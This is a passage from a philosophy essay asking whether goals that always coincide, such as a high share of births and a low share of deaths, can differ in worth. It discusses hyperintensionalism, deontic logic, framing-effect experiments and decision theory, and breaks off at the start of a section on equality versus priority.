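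A more direct argument concerns the word "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes versions of it to Max Cresswell and Robert Stalnaker. It applies to the maternity directors who look at shares. Let C be the proposition that at least 99% of pregnancies end in a live birth, and let D be the proposition that at most 1% end in a death. Suppose that C and D are different propositions, although they are true in exactly the same situations. A negation is true exactly when the proposition it negates is false, so "not C" and "not D" are also true in the same situations. If a negation is fully determined by when it is true, "not C" and "not D" are one proposition. That proposition has only one negation, which must be both C and D, so C and D are the same proposition, contrary to the supposition.

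Hyperintensionalists have to deny that only one proposition is true exactly when C is false. They then need another account of what "not" means.

### Jackson and Streumer on rightness

The philosopher Frank Jackson relied on a similar principle in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) to argue that moral properties are descriptive, meaning that we can express them without moral words. Stratton-Lake (2018) sets out and criticises this argument in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction*.

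Jackson assumes that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Suppose we describe a right act, and the whole world it belongs to, without using moral words. Any act that fits this description must be right, because it is exactly like the original act in every non-moral way. If we join such descriptions of every possible right act with "or", we get a description, D\*, that may be infinitely long but fits every possible right act and nothing else. So "right" and "D\*" are necessarily coextensive. If necessarily coextensive predicates always express the same property, then rightness is a descriptive property.

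Jackson thought that necessary coextension was a strong reason to treat two properties as identical, but not proof that they are. Bart Streumer is more confident. He thinks that necessarily coextensive properties are identical if properties are ways that objects can be, and he extends the argument from moral properties to all normative ones, including being a reason to believe something.

Streumer also has an argument that doesn't need D\*. If utilitarianism is true, "right" is necessarily coextensive with "maximises happiness", so rightness is a descriptive property. But whether rightness is descriptive can't depend on which moral theory is correct. So rightness must be descriptive even if utilitarianism is false.

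Streumer then argues that normative properties cannot be descriptive, and concludes that no normative properties exist. If he is right, neither maternity director has the better goal, because no goal is better than any other. He thinks that nobody can believe this conclusion, and counts that in its favour. Stratton-Lake replies that if we had to choose between the principle about coextensive predicates and the belief that rape is wrong, giving up the principle would be more sensible.

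But Stratton-Lake grants the principle in his main objection. If "right" and "D\*" name the same property, we have learned that there is only one property, just as astronomers learned that Hesperus and Phosphorus are one planet, but we haven't learned what the property is like. To call it descriptive, we would need to find something descriptive that makes all right acts alike, and fitting D\* doesn't do that. A green circle and a red square are both "green or square", but this doesn't make them similar. Perhaps right acts have nothing in common except that they are right.

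This agrees with Williamson's view that the identity gives neither name priority. If utilitarianism is necessarily true, intensionalism implies that people who want to maximise happiness want to do what is right, just as much as it implies the reverse. So it doesn't imply that people who want to do what is right "really" want only to maximise happiness.

Jackson's argument also implies that necessarily coextensive goals are much more common than the usual examples suggest. If it works up to the last step, then whatever the correct moral theory is, some non-moral goal is necessarily coextensive with "do what is right". But the description of that goal is infinite, so nobody could think of it or have the goal in those terms. Comparing the worth of two people's goals still requires a simpler pair, like rightness and happiness.

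One can also reject the last step. In *A Hyperintensional Approach To Normativity*, Federico Faroldi (2017) argues that arguments like Jackson's fail if properties themselves are hyperintensional, because two properties can then be distinct even if they necessarily apply to the same things.

### Explanations that run in one direction

Treating rightness and maximising happiness as the same property creates a problem for utilitarians. They usually think that an act is right because it maximises happiness, not the other way round. Stratton-Lake points out that identity is symmetrical, so if these are one property, neither can explain the other. He suggests that a utilitarian could instead say that an act is right because of the particular things that would make these particular people happy. This still explains why each act is right, but gives up the general explanation that attracted many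 of its supporters to utilitarianism.

Daniel Nolan thinks that explanation is hyperintensional, meaning that it can distinguish between necessarily equivalent things, and he mentions ethics among the subjects that may need such distinctions. *Sources of hyperintensionality* (Lenta 2023) defends his view that at least some of these distinctions are in the world, and not only in how we represent it. A standard example is Socrates and the set that has Socrates as its only member. Neither can exist without the other, but the set seems to exist because Socrates does, and not vice versa.

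Darragh Byrne and Naomi Thompson reply that we do need hyperintensional language to describe such cases accurately, but only because the language expresses ways of conceiving things. Lenta asks what mistake or limitation could be responsible. Someone may believe that a famous singer is a great artist but not believe this of the same man under his legal name, because they don't know that both names refer to him. But a person can know exactly who Socrates was, understand set theory perfectly, and still think the explanation goes only one way.

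Likewise, a utilitarian may know that an act is right in exactly the situations where it maximises happiness and still think that it is right because it maximises happiness, and not the reverse. Ignorance of the equivalence can't explain that judgement, which makes it harder to dismiss. This doesn't refute Byrne and Thompson, since a way of conceiving something needn't involve a mistake. But it is the best evidence from ethics for hyperintensional distinctions, because one of the main purposes of moral theories is to explain why acts are right.

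### Whether "ought" is hyperintensional

The evidence from "ought" is weaker. Suppose you ought to call your sister. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests it may still be false that you ought to call her and be identical to yourself, even though you can't do one without the other. Morality may require the call but have no bearing on your self-identity.

Faroldi (2019), in *Deontic Modals are Hyperintensional*, argues that we can't freely swap logically equivalent descriptions after words like "ought" and "may". In his best-known example, "you drive" is logically equivalent to "you drive, or you drive and drink", because each is true whenever the other is. But an obligation to drive doesn't seem to be the same as an obligation to drive or to drive and drink, because drinking and driving would seem to be an acceptable way to meet the second.

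Faroldi also argues that his approach solves several old puzzles. For example, if you ought to help a man who has been robbed, standard logics of obligation imply that he ought to have been robbed, since you can't help a robbed man unless someone robs him. Faroldi's logic avoids this result. He similarly claims that logically equivalent propositions can be different reasons for the same act.

Svoboda thinks the driving example shows only that "or" behaves strangely in instructions (*Are Deontic Modals Hyperintensional?*). The philosopher Alf Ross noticed in 1941 that "post the letter" seems to imply "post the letter or burn it", which sounds like permission to burn it. Logicians can deal with this in many ways without hyperintensionality. Equivalent instructions without "or" cause much less trouble. "You ought to drive and drive and drive" sounds odd, but it requires no more than "You ought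 to drive". The sentence about your sister seems odd in the same way. A person who calls her has done everything that either sentence requires.

In another of Faroldi's examples, the Pope might have an obligation to shake hands with Shakira when she has none to shake hands with him, although neither act can happen without the other. Svoboda answers that these are obligations of different people. "It ought to be the case that the Pope shakes hands with Shakira" doesn't assign the obligation to anyone, and it seems equivalent to the same sentence with the names reversed. Faroldi acknowledges in a note that tying each obligation to a person would deal with the example, but he thinks it would complicate the theory without making it more general.

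Svoboda's more important objection is that Faroldi's approach loses good inferences. Suppose that nobody is allowed to draw a square on the blackboard, but Tom may draw a regular quadrilateral. These rules contradict each other, because squares and regular quadrilaterals are necessarily the same figures. The contradiction is hard to explain if we can't swap one description for the other after "allowed". Faroldi's own logic also makes "Jim ought to buy oranges or tangerines" equivalent to "Jim ought to buy oranges, or Jim ought to buy tangerines", although Jim has a choice only under the first.

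The point about squares applies to the maternity service. Suppose a health ministry ordered the ward to make the share of deaths as low as possible, but forbade it to make the share of births as high as possible. The staff would rightly complain that nobody could obey both instructions, and would not accept the reply that the instructions concerned different things. Svoboda allows that someone may yet build a good hyperintensional logic of obligation. But the case for treating necessarily equivalent goals alike is strong where "ought" is used to tell people what to do.

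### Ice cream, furze and gorse

In *A Debate on Hyperintensionalism*, Fine and Williamson (2026) argued about the general question before the Oxford Socratic Society. Kit Fine gave an example about permission. He tells a boy called Johnny, "You may have ice cream." Johnny reasons that having ice cream is logically equivalent to either having ice cream or having both ice cream and chocolate, so he may do one or the other. If you may do one thing or another, you may do either. He concludes that he may have both ice cream and chocolate. He could use the same argument to get permission for anything else he wanted.

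Fine thinks the argument goes wrong at the start, because the two descriptions of what Johnny may do differ in meaning. An intensionalist has to find the mistake elsewhere, most obviously in the step from "you may do one thing or another" to "you may do either". Perhaps we usually assume that a person who says the first is offering a choice, even though that isn't part of what the words mean. This reply seems workable, though Fine's explanation is simpler.

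Fine's main point is that language can be more fine-grained than reality. He grants for the sake of argument that facts that necessarily obtain together are always one fact, though he doesn't believe it. Even so, a sentence may correspond to several possible facts. "It is rainy or windy" could be true because it is rainy or because it is windy. "Johnny is having ice cream" corresponds to one possible fact, while "Johnny is having ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate" corresponds to two. These sentences are necessarily equivalent, but they correspond to the world in different ways, and a word like "may" can be sensitive to that difference.

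This is of limited help to someone who prefers one maternity director's goal to the other. "At least 99% of pregnancies end in a live birth" can be true in many ways, depending on which children live, and "At most 1% end in a death" can apparently be true in the same ways. If a child's living and the same child's not dying are one fact, neither sentence has a possible truthmaker (a fact that would make it true) that the other lacks. So "ought" could be hyperintensional in Fine's way without distinguishing between these goals.

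Williamson objects that the idea of making sentences true works well for "or" and "and", but poorly for absences. It is hard to say what makes it true that there are no dragons, except that there are no dragons. Fine suggests going through everything in the universe, noting that each thing isn't a dragon, and adding that these are all the things there are. But Williamson points out that this last claim is also about an absence. Fine replies that he is giving a theory of meaning, which can include negative facts without taking a view on what the world ultimately contains.

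Williamson mainly targets the intuitions behind hyperintensionalism. "Furze" and "gorse" are synonyms that name a prickly shrub. "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" sounds true, but it sounds false if the last word is changed to "furze". Yet swapping synonyms can't change whether the sentence is true. According to Williamson, we judge "A because B" by a rule of thumb, asking whether B would helpfully answer "Why A?", and "furze is furze" wouldn't. The rule is quick and usually reliable, but it can make us mistake a difference between words for a difference in the world.

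If he is right, the utilitarian's judgement about rightness is suspect too. "Because it maximises happiness" is a helpful answer to someone who asks why an act is right, while "because it is right" is useless to someone who asks why it maximises happiness. We would judge the two answers this way even if rightness and maximising happiness were the same property.

Fine replies that we can remove the influence of the words by asking about the things themselves. Furze and gorse are the same plant, and if we ask whether that plant is as prickly as itself because it is the same plant, there seems to be nothing to explain. Fine is happy to abandon this example, but others still hold. For instance, the proposition that it is raining still seems to be true because it is raining, and not the other way round.

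This test gives different results for different pairs of goals. Once we have described exactly which pregnancies end in birth and which end in death, it hardly makes sense to ask whether that state of affairs is better as a high share of births or as a low share of deaths. The apparent difference disappears, as it does for furze and gorse. But many people will still think that the property of maximising happiness explains the property of being right. An intensionalist will say that these are the same property, so the test can't settle this case without assuming an answer to the dispute.

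Williamson (2025) makes a related argument about essence in *Essences, Heuristics, and Metaphysical Illusions*. Fine argued in 1994 that Socrates is essentially Socrates but not essentially a member of the set that contains only him. Williamson argues that similar reasoning about numbers is provably unsound. His proof uses only the standard logic of identity and doesn't assume intensionalism. If it works, hyperintensionalists can't dismiss all doubts about their intuitions as products of a rival theory.

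The January 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several replies to Williamson. Francesco Berto argues that rules of thumb aren't enough to save the possible-worlds account of what sentences and thoughts are about. Most of the other replies concern conditionals ("if" sentences), which Williamson explains in a similar way. Daniel Rothschild calls Williamson's theory of conditionals underdeveloped science. Joe Salerno and Berto each argue that Williamson misidentifies the rules people use, and Karolina Krzyżanowska and Igor Douven object to his account of how people accept conditionals from one another. Other critics say experiments contradict his claims.

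Williamson says that his rules of thumb are psychological hypotheses that must be tested against evidence. If he is wrong about "if", we have some reason to doubt his general approach, but he could still be right about "because". To test his explanation of moral judgements, psychologists would have to find out whether people's views about what makes an act right vary with how helpful the answer is, even when the facts are the same.

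Fine also offered a way to accept intensionalism but not Williamson's conclusions about morality. He thinks it is necessary that torturing babies for fun is wrong, but only in a normative sense of "necessary". If this necessity is weaker than the necessity that 7 is prime, there is a possible situation, in the broadest sense, in which torturing babies for fun isn't wrong. The two properties are then different even by Williamson's standard. The same reply would distinguish rightness from maximising happiness, but not high shares of births from low shares of deaths, since arithmetic and the definition of "death" guarantee that these coincide. We would also have to believe that torture for fun could, in some sense, have been permissible, which many people will find harder to accept than an odd claim about properties.

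### What intensionalism rules out

Intensionalism has no consequences for directors who look only at the numbers of births and deaths. Those goals could have different outcomes if the number of pregnancies changed, so intensionalists can agree that one is better. For directors who look at shares, intensionalism implies that having a higher share of births than another year is the same relation as having a lower share of deaths than that year. The two rankings are therefore one ranking, and whatever is true of it, such as that it puts the better years first, is true whichever name we use. So it can't be better for the ward to follow one ranking than the other, or good for its own sake to achieve one result but not the other. Nor can it be true that the director ought to aim at one and not the other, unless "ought" is sensitive to words in the way Fine suggests.

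An intensionalist who thinks wanting is a relation between a person and a state of affairs must accept that anyone who wants a high share of births also wants a low share of deaths, whether or not they would put it that way. So this intensionalist can't criticise a director for wanting only one of them.

But intensionalists can still distinguish between the directors' states of mind. One director might think about births all day and never about deaths, and another might do the opposite. A person can be in either state without being in the other, so by Williamson's own principle these are different properties of people. One may be better to have than the other, because of its effects or what it reveals about the person. Intensionalism only rules out the explanation that one director's goal has a better object.

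Intensionalists can also distinguish Peter's motive from Ruth's. Peter visits his neighbour because the neighbour is lonely. Being lonely is not necessarily coextensive with being someone God commands us to visit, since God could command a visit to someone who is ill but has plenty of company. So Peter and Ruth respond to different facts, and an intensionalist can admire Peter for responding to the loneliness. Intensionalism affects the case only if Peter goes simply because the visit is good, and Ruth simply because God commands it.

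An intensionalist who assumes that goodness and God's commands necessarily coincide will say that both are responding to the same feature of the visit. If Peter still deserves more credit, it must be because it is better to think of that feature as goodness. Similarly, Jules wants to do what maximises pleasure. On this view, if maximising pleasure necessarily coincides with being right, Jules already wants to do what is right, only without thinking of it as right.

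## Whether it is irrational to treat one outcome differently under two descriptions

Even if a high share of births and a low share of deaths are the same outcome, a person could care more about it under one description than the other. Most decision theorists consider this irrational, at least if the person knows the outcome is the same. Psychologists have found that people often do it, even when lives are at stake, but disagree about how often it is a mistake.

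### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known experiment is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read how many people each programme would save, and another group of 155 read how many would die.

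| Wording | Certain result | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is (28%) |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die (78%) |

Both groups had the same two options, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. Yet 72% chose the certain result under the first wording and 22% under the second. Each student saw only one version, but if the groups were alike, at least half the students would have switched from the certain result to the gamble when the wording changed. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university teachers and doctors.

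Their explanation is that people judge results as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each further gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. Suppose the felt value of saving n people is √n, and the felt badness of n deaths is also √n. Saving 200 people for certain then has a value of about 14, while a 1/3 chance of saving 600 has a value of only about 8. But 400 certain deaths have a badness of 20, while a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths has a badness of only about 16. So people will avoid the gamble if they think about lives saved and take it if they think about deaths.

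Each way of scoring is coherent by itself. Someone who always maximised the average of √(lives saved) would choose the certain result under both wordings, and someone who always minimised the average of √(deaths) would choose the gamble under both. Like the directors who squared their counts, these two people have goals that can lead to different choices when risk is involved. The students' behaviour suggests that the wording moved many of them from one goal to the other, which is different from preferring one of two goals that would always lead to the same choice.

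A study of medical treatment is closer to the case of the maternity directors who look at shares. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982) asked 238 patients with chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many of every 100 patients would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would be dead.

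| Treatment | After treatment | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 alive, 10 dead | 68 alive, 32 dead | 34 alive, 66 dead |
| Radiation | 100 alive, 0 dead | 77 alive, 23 dead | 22 alive, 78 dead |

Among those who read the survival figures, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the death figures. Cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% apparently impresses people more than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%. The wording affected experienced doctors as much as patients.

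*Numbers do not add up* points out that this pattern is the reverse of the one in the disease problem. Surgery, the riskier treatment, was more popular when people read about survival. So wording doesn't simply make people cautious about gains and bold about losses, and a theory that fits one experiment may fail on the other.

### Why decision theorists call it an error

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people who reverse their choice in this way violate a basic requirement of reason. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), they call this requirement invariance, which means that different representations of the same choice should lead to the same preference. The economist Kenneth Arrow called it extensionality, and many psychologists now call it description invariance. Critics have challenged other principles of expected utility theory, but Tversky and Kahneman thought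 this one so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it.

Tversky and Kahneman also showed that treating one outcome differently under two descriptions can be costly. They offered 150 people two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people, 73%, took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman described the combined gambles to another 86 people, all chose the better one.

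A director could lose money in a similar way. Suppose there are 1,000 pregnancies, and the director pays £100 to replace a guarantee of at least 990 births with a guarantee of at most 10 deaths, because he or she prefers the second. The two guarantees are equivalent, and if the director knows this, the payment is hard to defend. It also conflicts with Jeffrey's theory, in which both guarantees have the same desirability.

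But a director can aim at fewer deaths without wanting to make this exchange. Description invariance restricts people's preferences between options, and the two directors have the same preferences between all the options the ward could face. An observer who thinks more highly of one director doesn't violate it either, because the observer is comparing two people with different thoughts, not one outcome under two descriptions. So even if rationality requires invariance, we need a further argument to show that the two goals have equal worth.

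### Framing and moral judgement

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants to estimate how much such wording affects moral judgements. In some of the experiments, people decided whether to divert a runaway trolley, and more agreed to act when the wording was about saving people than when it was about killing them.

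In studies where each person saw only one wording, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read the higher-rated wording has about a 64% chance of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who read the other, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect. However, small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published research, and a suspicious number of results were only just statistically significant. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical results to correct for the missing studies, the estimate fell to 0.22, or a chance of about 56%.

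Even the smaller figure may be weak evidence about moral judgement in general. About 85% of the results from these studies came from the disease problem or a modified version of it, in which participants say which programme they favour, not which one is right or what they think of someone who chooses it. However, the effect was about as large in scenarios without lives at stake (0.43) as in those with them (0.51).

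The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks framing effects undermine moral intuitions. If people reach opposite verdicts on the same case under two wordings, at least one verdict is wrong, even if we can't tell which. A way of forming judgements that often produces such conflicts is unreliable, so we shouldn't trust it without independent support. Joshua May replied that framing changes only a minority of moral judgements, and only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute his estimates and argue that there would be a problem even if he were right. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four kinds of moral framing effect by giving the same people both versions. They concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable.

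People react differently to "saved" and "die" even when nothing else changes, so they would probably feel that it is more humane to want births than to dread deaths whether or not the two goals differed in worth. This is a reason to be suspicious of that feeling, but the experiments can't show that the goals are equally good. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument also needs the premise that the difference in wording is morally irrelevant. Few people would deny this about the disease problem, since it would be odd if the right number of lives to gamble with depended on the word "saved". But someone who thinks that goals with the same outcomes can differ in worth denies it about some other pairs of descriptions, and the experiments don't test whether they are right.

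In a more relevant experiment, researchers would describe both directors to the same people, explain that the directors would always make the same decisions, and ask whether one has the better goal. If people no longer preferred one director after the explanation, the simplest conclusion would be that they had imagined the directors behaving differently. If they still preferred one, we would know that they value something besides behaviour, but not whether they are right to value it.

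### Whether the wordings are equivalent

People who reverse their choice have made an error only if both wordings give them the same information. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that the two wordings of the disease problem give different information. He thinks people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". The programme might then save more than 200 people under the first wording, but fewer under the second. If so, people could sensibly choose the programme over a gamble when they read the first wording and choose the gamble when they read the second.

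With the original wording, 58% of Mandel's participants chose the certain result when they read about lives saved, and 26% did when they read about deaths. When he added the word "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. In another experiment he asked people how they had understood the numbers. Most had read them as minimums, and only those people showed a framing effect.

Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the first of these experiments in *Exactly*, with about 98 people in each condition compared with Mandel's 38 or so. They still found a strong framing effect when the wording included "exactly", and noted that the reduction in Mandel's own data could have been due to chance. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a class exercise for years. Among 250 students in two recent years, 63% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 lives, but only 25% did when it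 was described as letting 400 people die. Mandel's explanation also works less well for gambles with money, where people show similar reversals but are unlikely to read a sure gain of a stated sum as "at least" that sum.

A related criticism is that each wording leaves out part of the certain result. When Anton Kühberger described it in full, as 200 people saved and 400 not saved, the framing effect disappeared. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* reports tests of 81 variants that support the conclusion in its title. So some of the effect seems to arise because people attend to whichever part of the outcome the wording mentions. This fits the charge of error rather well, because the wording has less influence on people who see the whole outcome.

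McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, defend people's reactions in a different way. Two statements can be true in exactly the same situations and still give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. For example, people are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably infer that someone has been drinking from it.

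Speakers also reveal their opinions by how they describe an outcome. In one experiment, people gave a research team a larger budget when told that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when told that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie then described a strong or a weak team and asked people to report its record to a manager. People were more likely to mention successes if the team was strong. The people setting budgets may therefore have been right to treat a report of successes as a recommendation.

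This is a good explanation of why a treatment with an "85% survival rate" sounds better than one with a "15% mortality rate". As McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't yet explain the disease problem, because each wording there applies to both programmes. To explain the reversal, one would have to show that a speaker who talks about lives saved is hinting that the certain option is better than the gamble.

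What people infer from a description can explain much of their reaction to the directors. Someone who hears a director talk constantly about deaths may infer that the ward has recently had too many, or that the director is anxious. Someone who hears about births may infer that things are going well. These guesses are reasonable, but we would have no basis for them if we knew that each director had picked a slogan by tossing a coin. If one director still seemed to have the better goal, something other than these inferences would have to explain why.

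### When there is no best option

Description invariance also assumes that a rational person can rank all the options. Sher and McKenzie question this assumption in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*. If you thought the two disease programmes were equally good, one more life saved by the first would make you prefer it. Many people would still be unsure, because they have no settled view about how to weigh saving some people for certain against a chance of saving everyone.

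Someone in this position can choose the certain result under one wording and the gamble under the other without choosing something worse by their own standards. The same is true of a person who cares only about the average number of lives saved, which is 200 for both programmes. The reversal by itself therefore doesn't prove that anyone has reasoned badly.

But this defence does little to help someone who thinks one of two goals with the same outcomes is better. It allows wording to settle a choice that a person's values leave open, as a coin toss might, but it doesn't imply that the wording is a reason to choose either programme.

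Respondents who answer inconsistently disagree about whether they have made a mistake. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984, without giving figures, that people are typically puzzled when they see that their answers conflict, and want to be consistent. Deborah Frisch later gave each participant both versions of the disease problem. Among those who answered inconsistently, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said they should have treated the two versions alike.

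McKenzie and colleagues have since given people both versions of a slightly modified disease problem. Under the first wording, 71% chose the certain result, compared with 55% under the second, and about 20% switched answers between the two. The researchers then showed people the versions side by side, explained that they differed only in wording, and asked how reasonable it was to answer them differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4 overall, 1.3 among people who had switched, and 0.1 among the rest. Reading arguments for and against invariance made almost no difference. These results cover only the 53% of participants who correctly answered a question about the arguments, so they don't simply reflect confusion about the arguments.

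This is awkward for Tversky and Kahneman, who required a person to have the same preference under both descriptions only if the person would, on reflection, regard them as describing the same problem. It counts less against invariance itself, because an average near the middle of the scale suggests that most people have no firm opinion, and a person can be wrong about what is reasonable.

### Preferences over descriptions

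Standard decision theory gives each outcome one utility, however it is described, so it cannot represent these reversals. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) proposes a model that starts with sentences instead of outcomes. Each option is a small computer program, such as "if t is true, do a; otherwise, do b", where t is a sentence about the world.

They apply the model to the choice between surgery and radiation. Let t₁ be the sentence that gives all the survival figures, and t₂ the sentence that gives all the death figures. People who read the survival figures are in effect choosing between

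if t₁ then surgery, else a, and

if t₁ then radiation, else a,

where a is any fixed alternative. People who read the death figures face the same choice with t₂ in place of t₁. To a reader who knows arithmetic, t₁ and t₂ are true together, but nothing in the model forces the person choosing to see this. So a person can prefer surgery given t₁ and radiation given t₂ and still satisfy all the model's axioms. Blume and colleagues prove that anyone who satisfies the axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, but over states and outcomes as that person conceives them. These may include a state in which 90 of 100 patients survive an operation but it is not true that 10 die.

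The model can also include a list of things the person takes for granted. If the list includes "90 live if and only if 10 die", and similar statements for the other figures, the two versions become the same choice, and the person should no longer respond to them differently. The model therefore makes sense of a director who hasn't noticed that births and deaths add up to 1,000, but it doesn't support one who has noticed and still thinks fewer deaths would be better than more births.

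*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) extends the model to options that are closer to goals. Each basic option, do(φ), is to make a sentence φ true, such as "the minimum wage is $15". Since φ could be true in many ways, the person has to imagine one, which the model treats as the closest state in which φ is true. Someone who hears "every citizen must be paid at least $15 an hour" may picture different effects from someone who hears "every business must pay its employees at least $15 an hour". "Make it true that at most 10 babies die" may bring to mind better emergency equipment, while "make it true that at least 990 are born alive" may bring to mind better care during pregnancy. A person who prefers one of these goals may be comparing two different plans. However, if closeness depends on a fixed ordering of states, any two sentences that are true in the same states lead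 to the same closest state, so this difference disappears.

Other researchers think that language matters even when people fully understand the options. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments in which words with moral associations changed what people did. In one, a person proposes how to divide some money and another can refuse, in which case neither gets anything. People are more likely to refuse when the experimenters call this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they call it "reducing the proposer's payoff". The name seems to change their view of which action is morally right. In another, people choose between an equal division of money and an unequal one with a larger total. More people choose the larger total when it is labelled "more generous", and more choose the equal division when it is labelled "more fair".

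Capraro and colleagues conclude that economists should let utility depend on how people describe actions, as well as on the results. By results they mean who receives how much money, which is only part of a complete outcome. Some of their evidence can therefore be explained without preferences over descriptions. For example, people treat the same sums differently when they have to lie to get the larger one, but the lie is part of what happens. The effects of labels such as "generous" and "fair" are better evidence for such preferences. Even so, each label draws attention to a real feature of the division, and a person who already had both features in mind might ignore the label.

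Chang (2026), in *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*, offers an explanation in which people's ranking of outcomes never changes. Everyone ranks 600 survivors above 200, and 200 above none. But a gamble has several possible outcomes, so people need a rule for comparing it with a certain result. Comparing worst cases favors the certain result (200 survivors against none), while comparing best cases favors the gamble (600 against 200). Building on an analysis by Li and Xie, Chang suggests that talk of survival leads people to compare worst cases and talk of death leads them to compare best cases.

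Chang proves that a change of decision rule is not equivalent to any change in the ranking of outcomes. In the disease problem, someone who always compared worst cases could come to favour the gamble only by deciding that saving no one is at least as good as saving 200 people. That person would then also choose differently between guaranteed outcomes, whereas someone who changed only their rule would not.

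The rules are too simple to be a full explanation because they ignore probabilities. A person who compared only best cases would give up 200 certain survivors for a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone. The account also seems to predict the opposite of what the cancer study found. Only surgery carries a risk of immediate death, so people who compared worst cases should have avoided it when they read about survival, but that was when they liked it most.

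Each rule also treats the two directors' goals alike, because it applies to sets of outcomes, and "at least 990 births" and "at most 10 deaths" pick out the same set on the ward. A person can judge the goals differently only by switching rules when the wording changes.

### Agamemnon and Maurice

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes the stronger claim that a rational person may value one outcome differently under two descriptions while knowing that it is one outcome. His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek king whose fleet cannot sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, and he would rather fail them than murder his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering her are the same thing.

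If O is the sacrifice and F is abandoning the fleet, Agamemnon seems to prefer O to F and also F to O. Bermúdez thinks this can be a reasonable response to a terrible choice, because each description brings out a real reason and Agamemnon would miss something if he considered only one. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, finds the case unconvincing and objects that Bermúdez pays too little attention to whether the descriptions used in experiments are really equivalent. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, goes further than Bermúdez and argues that even reversals in many of the standard experiments may be rational.

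A simpler account is that Agamemnon hasn't made up his mind. He thinks that obeying a goddess counts in favour of the sacrifice and that killing his daughter counts against it. Each of his two preferences holds only if nothing else is at stake. He needs a third preference that considers all the features of the sacrifice together, and then he can't prefer both O to F and F to O. This account keeps the most attractive part of Bermúdez's view, that a person should look at a hard choice under more than one description before deciding.

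The philosopher John Broome had already suggested how to reconcile apparently inconsistent preferences with the usual rules. In his example from *Weighing Goods* (1991), Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. These preferences seem circular. Broome distinguishes staying home when the alternative is Rome from staying home when the alternative is mountaineering. Only the second is cowardly, so they are different outcomes and the preferences are not circular. In general, Broome holds that we should treat outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

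On this principle, nobody can rationally prefer an outcome to itself, so any rational preference must be between two different outcomes. Maurice's case fits this well because it involves two situations that really differ. Agamemnon's doesn't, because a single killing is both obedient and murderous, and he can't obey without murdering.

Broome's principle would be empty if any preference were enough to divide an outcome in two. A student who reversed their choice in the disease problem could then say that 200 people being saved and 400 people dying were different outcomes. Broome therefore needs, and accepts, some limits on what it is rational to care about. To defend one director with his principle, we would have to find a difference between a child's living and the same child's not dying that could justify a preference, and it is hard to think of one.

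Bermúdez's view favours neither director. The word "death" may remind a director that each child has something to lose, and the word "birth" may remind a director what the child stands to gain. If each description draws attention to a reason that is easy to miss under the other, the better director is the one who can think about the ward in both ways.

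## Whether moral aims that rank every outcome alike are one aim

The two maternity directors could easily accept the same moral theory and differ only in what they dwell on. More surprisingly, people who accept rival moral theories can also rank every outcome alike. Some philosophers conclude that such theories were never really rivals. Others think that two theories can require the same actions in every possible situation but for different reasons.

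Egalitarians and prioritarians may be an example. *Introduction to the Symposium on Equality versus Priority* (Voorhoeve, 2015) defines both views. Egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be unfairly worse off than others. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how anyone else is doing.

### Equality and priority to the worse off

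Suppose a prioritarian scores a distribution of well-being by adding the square roots of each person's well-being. If one person has 9 and another has 1, the score is 3 + 1 = 4. If both have 4, the score is 2 + 2 = 4. So (9, 1) and (4, 4) are equally good, although average well-being is 5 in the first and 4 in the second.

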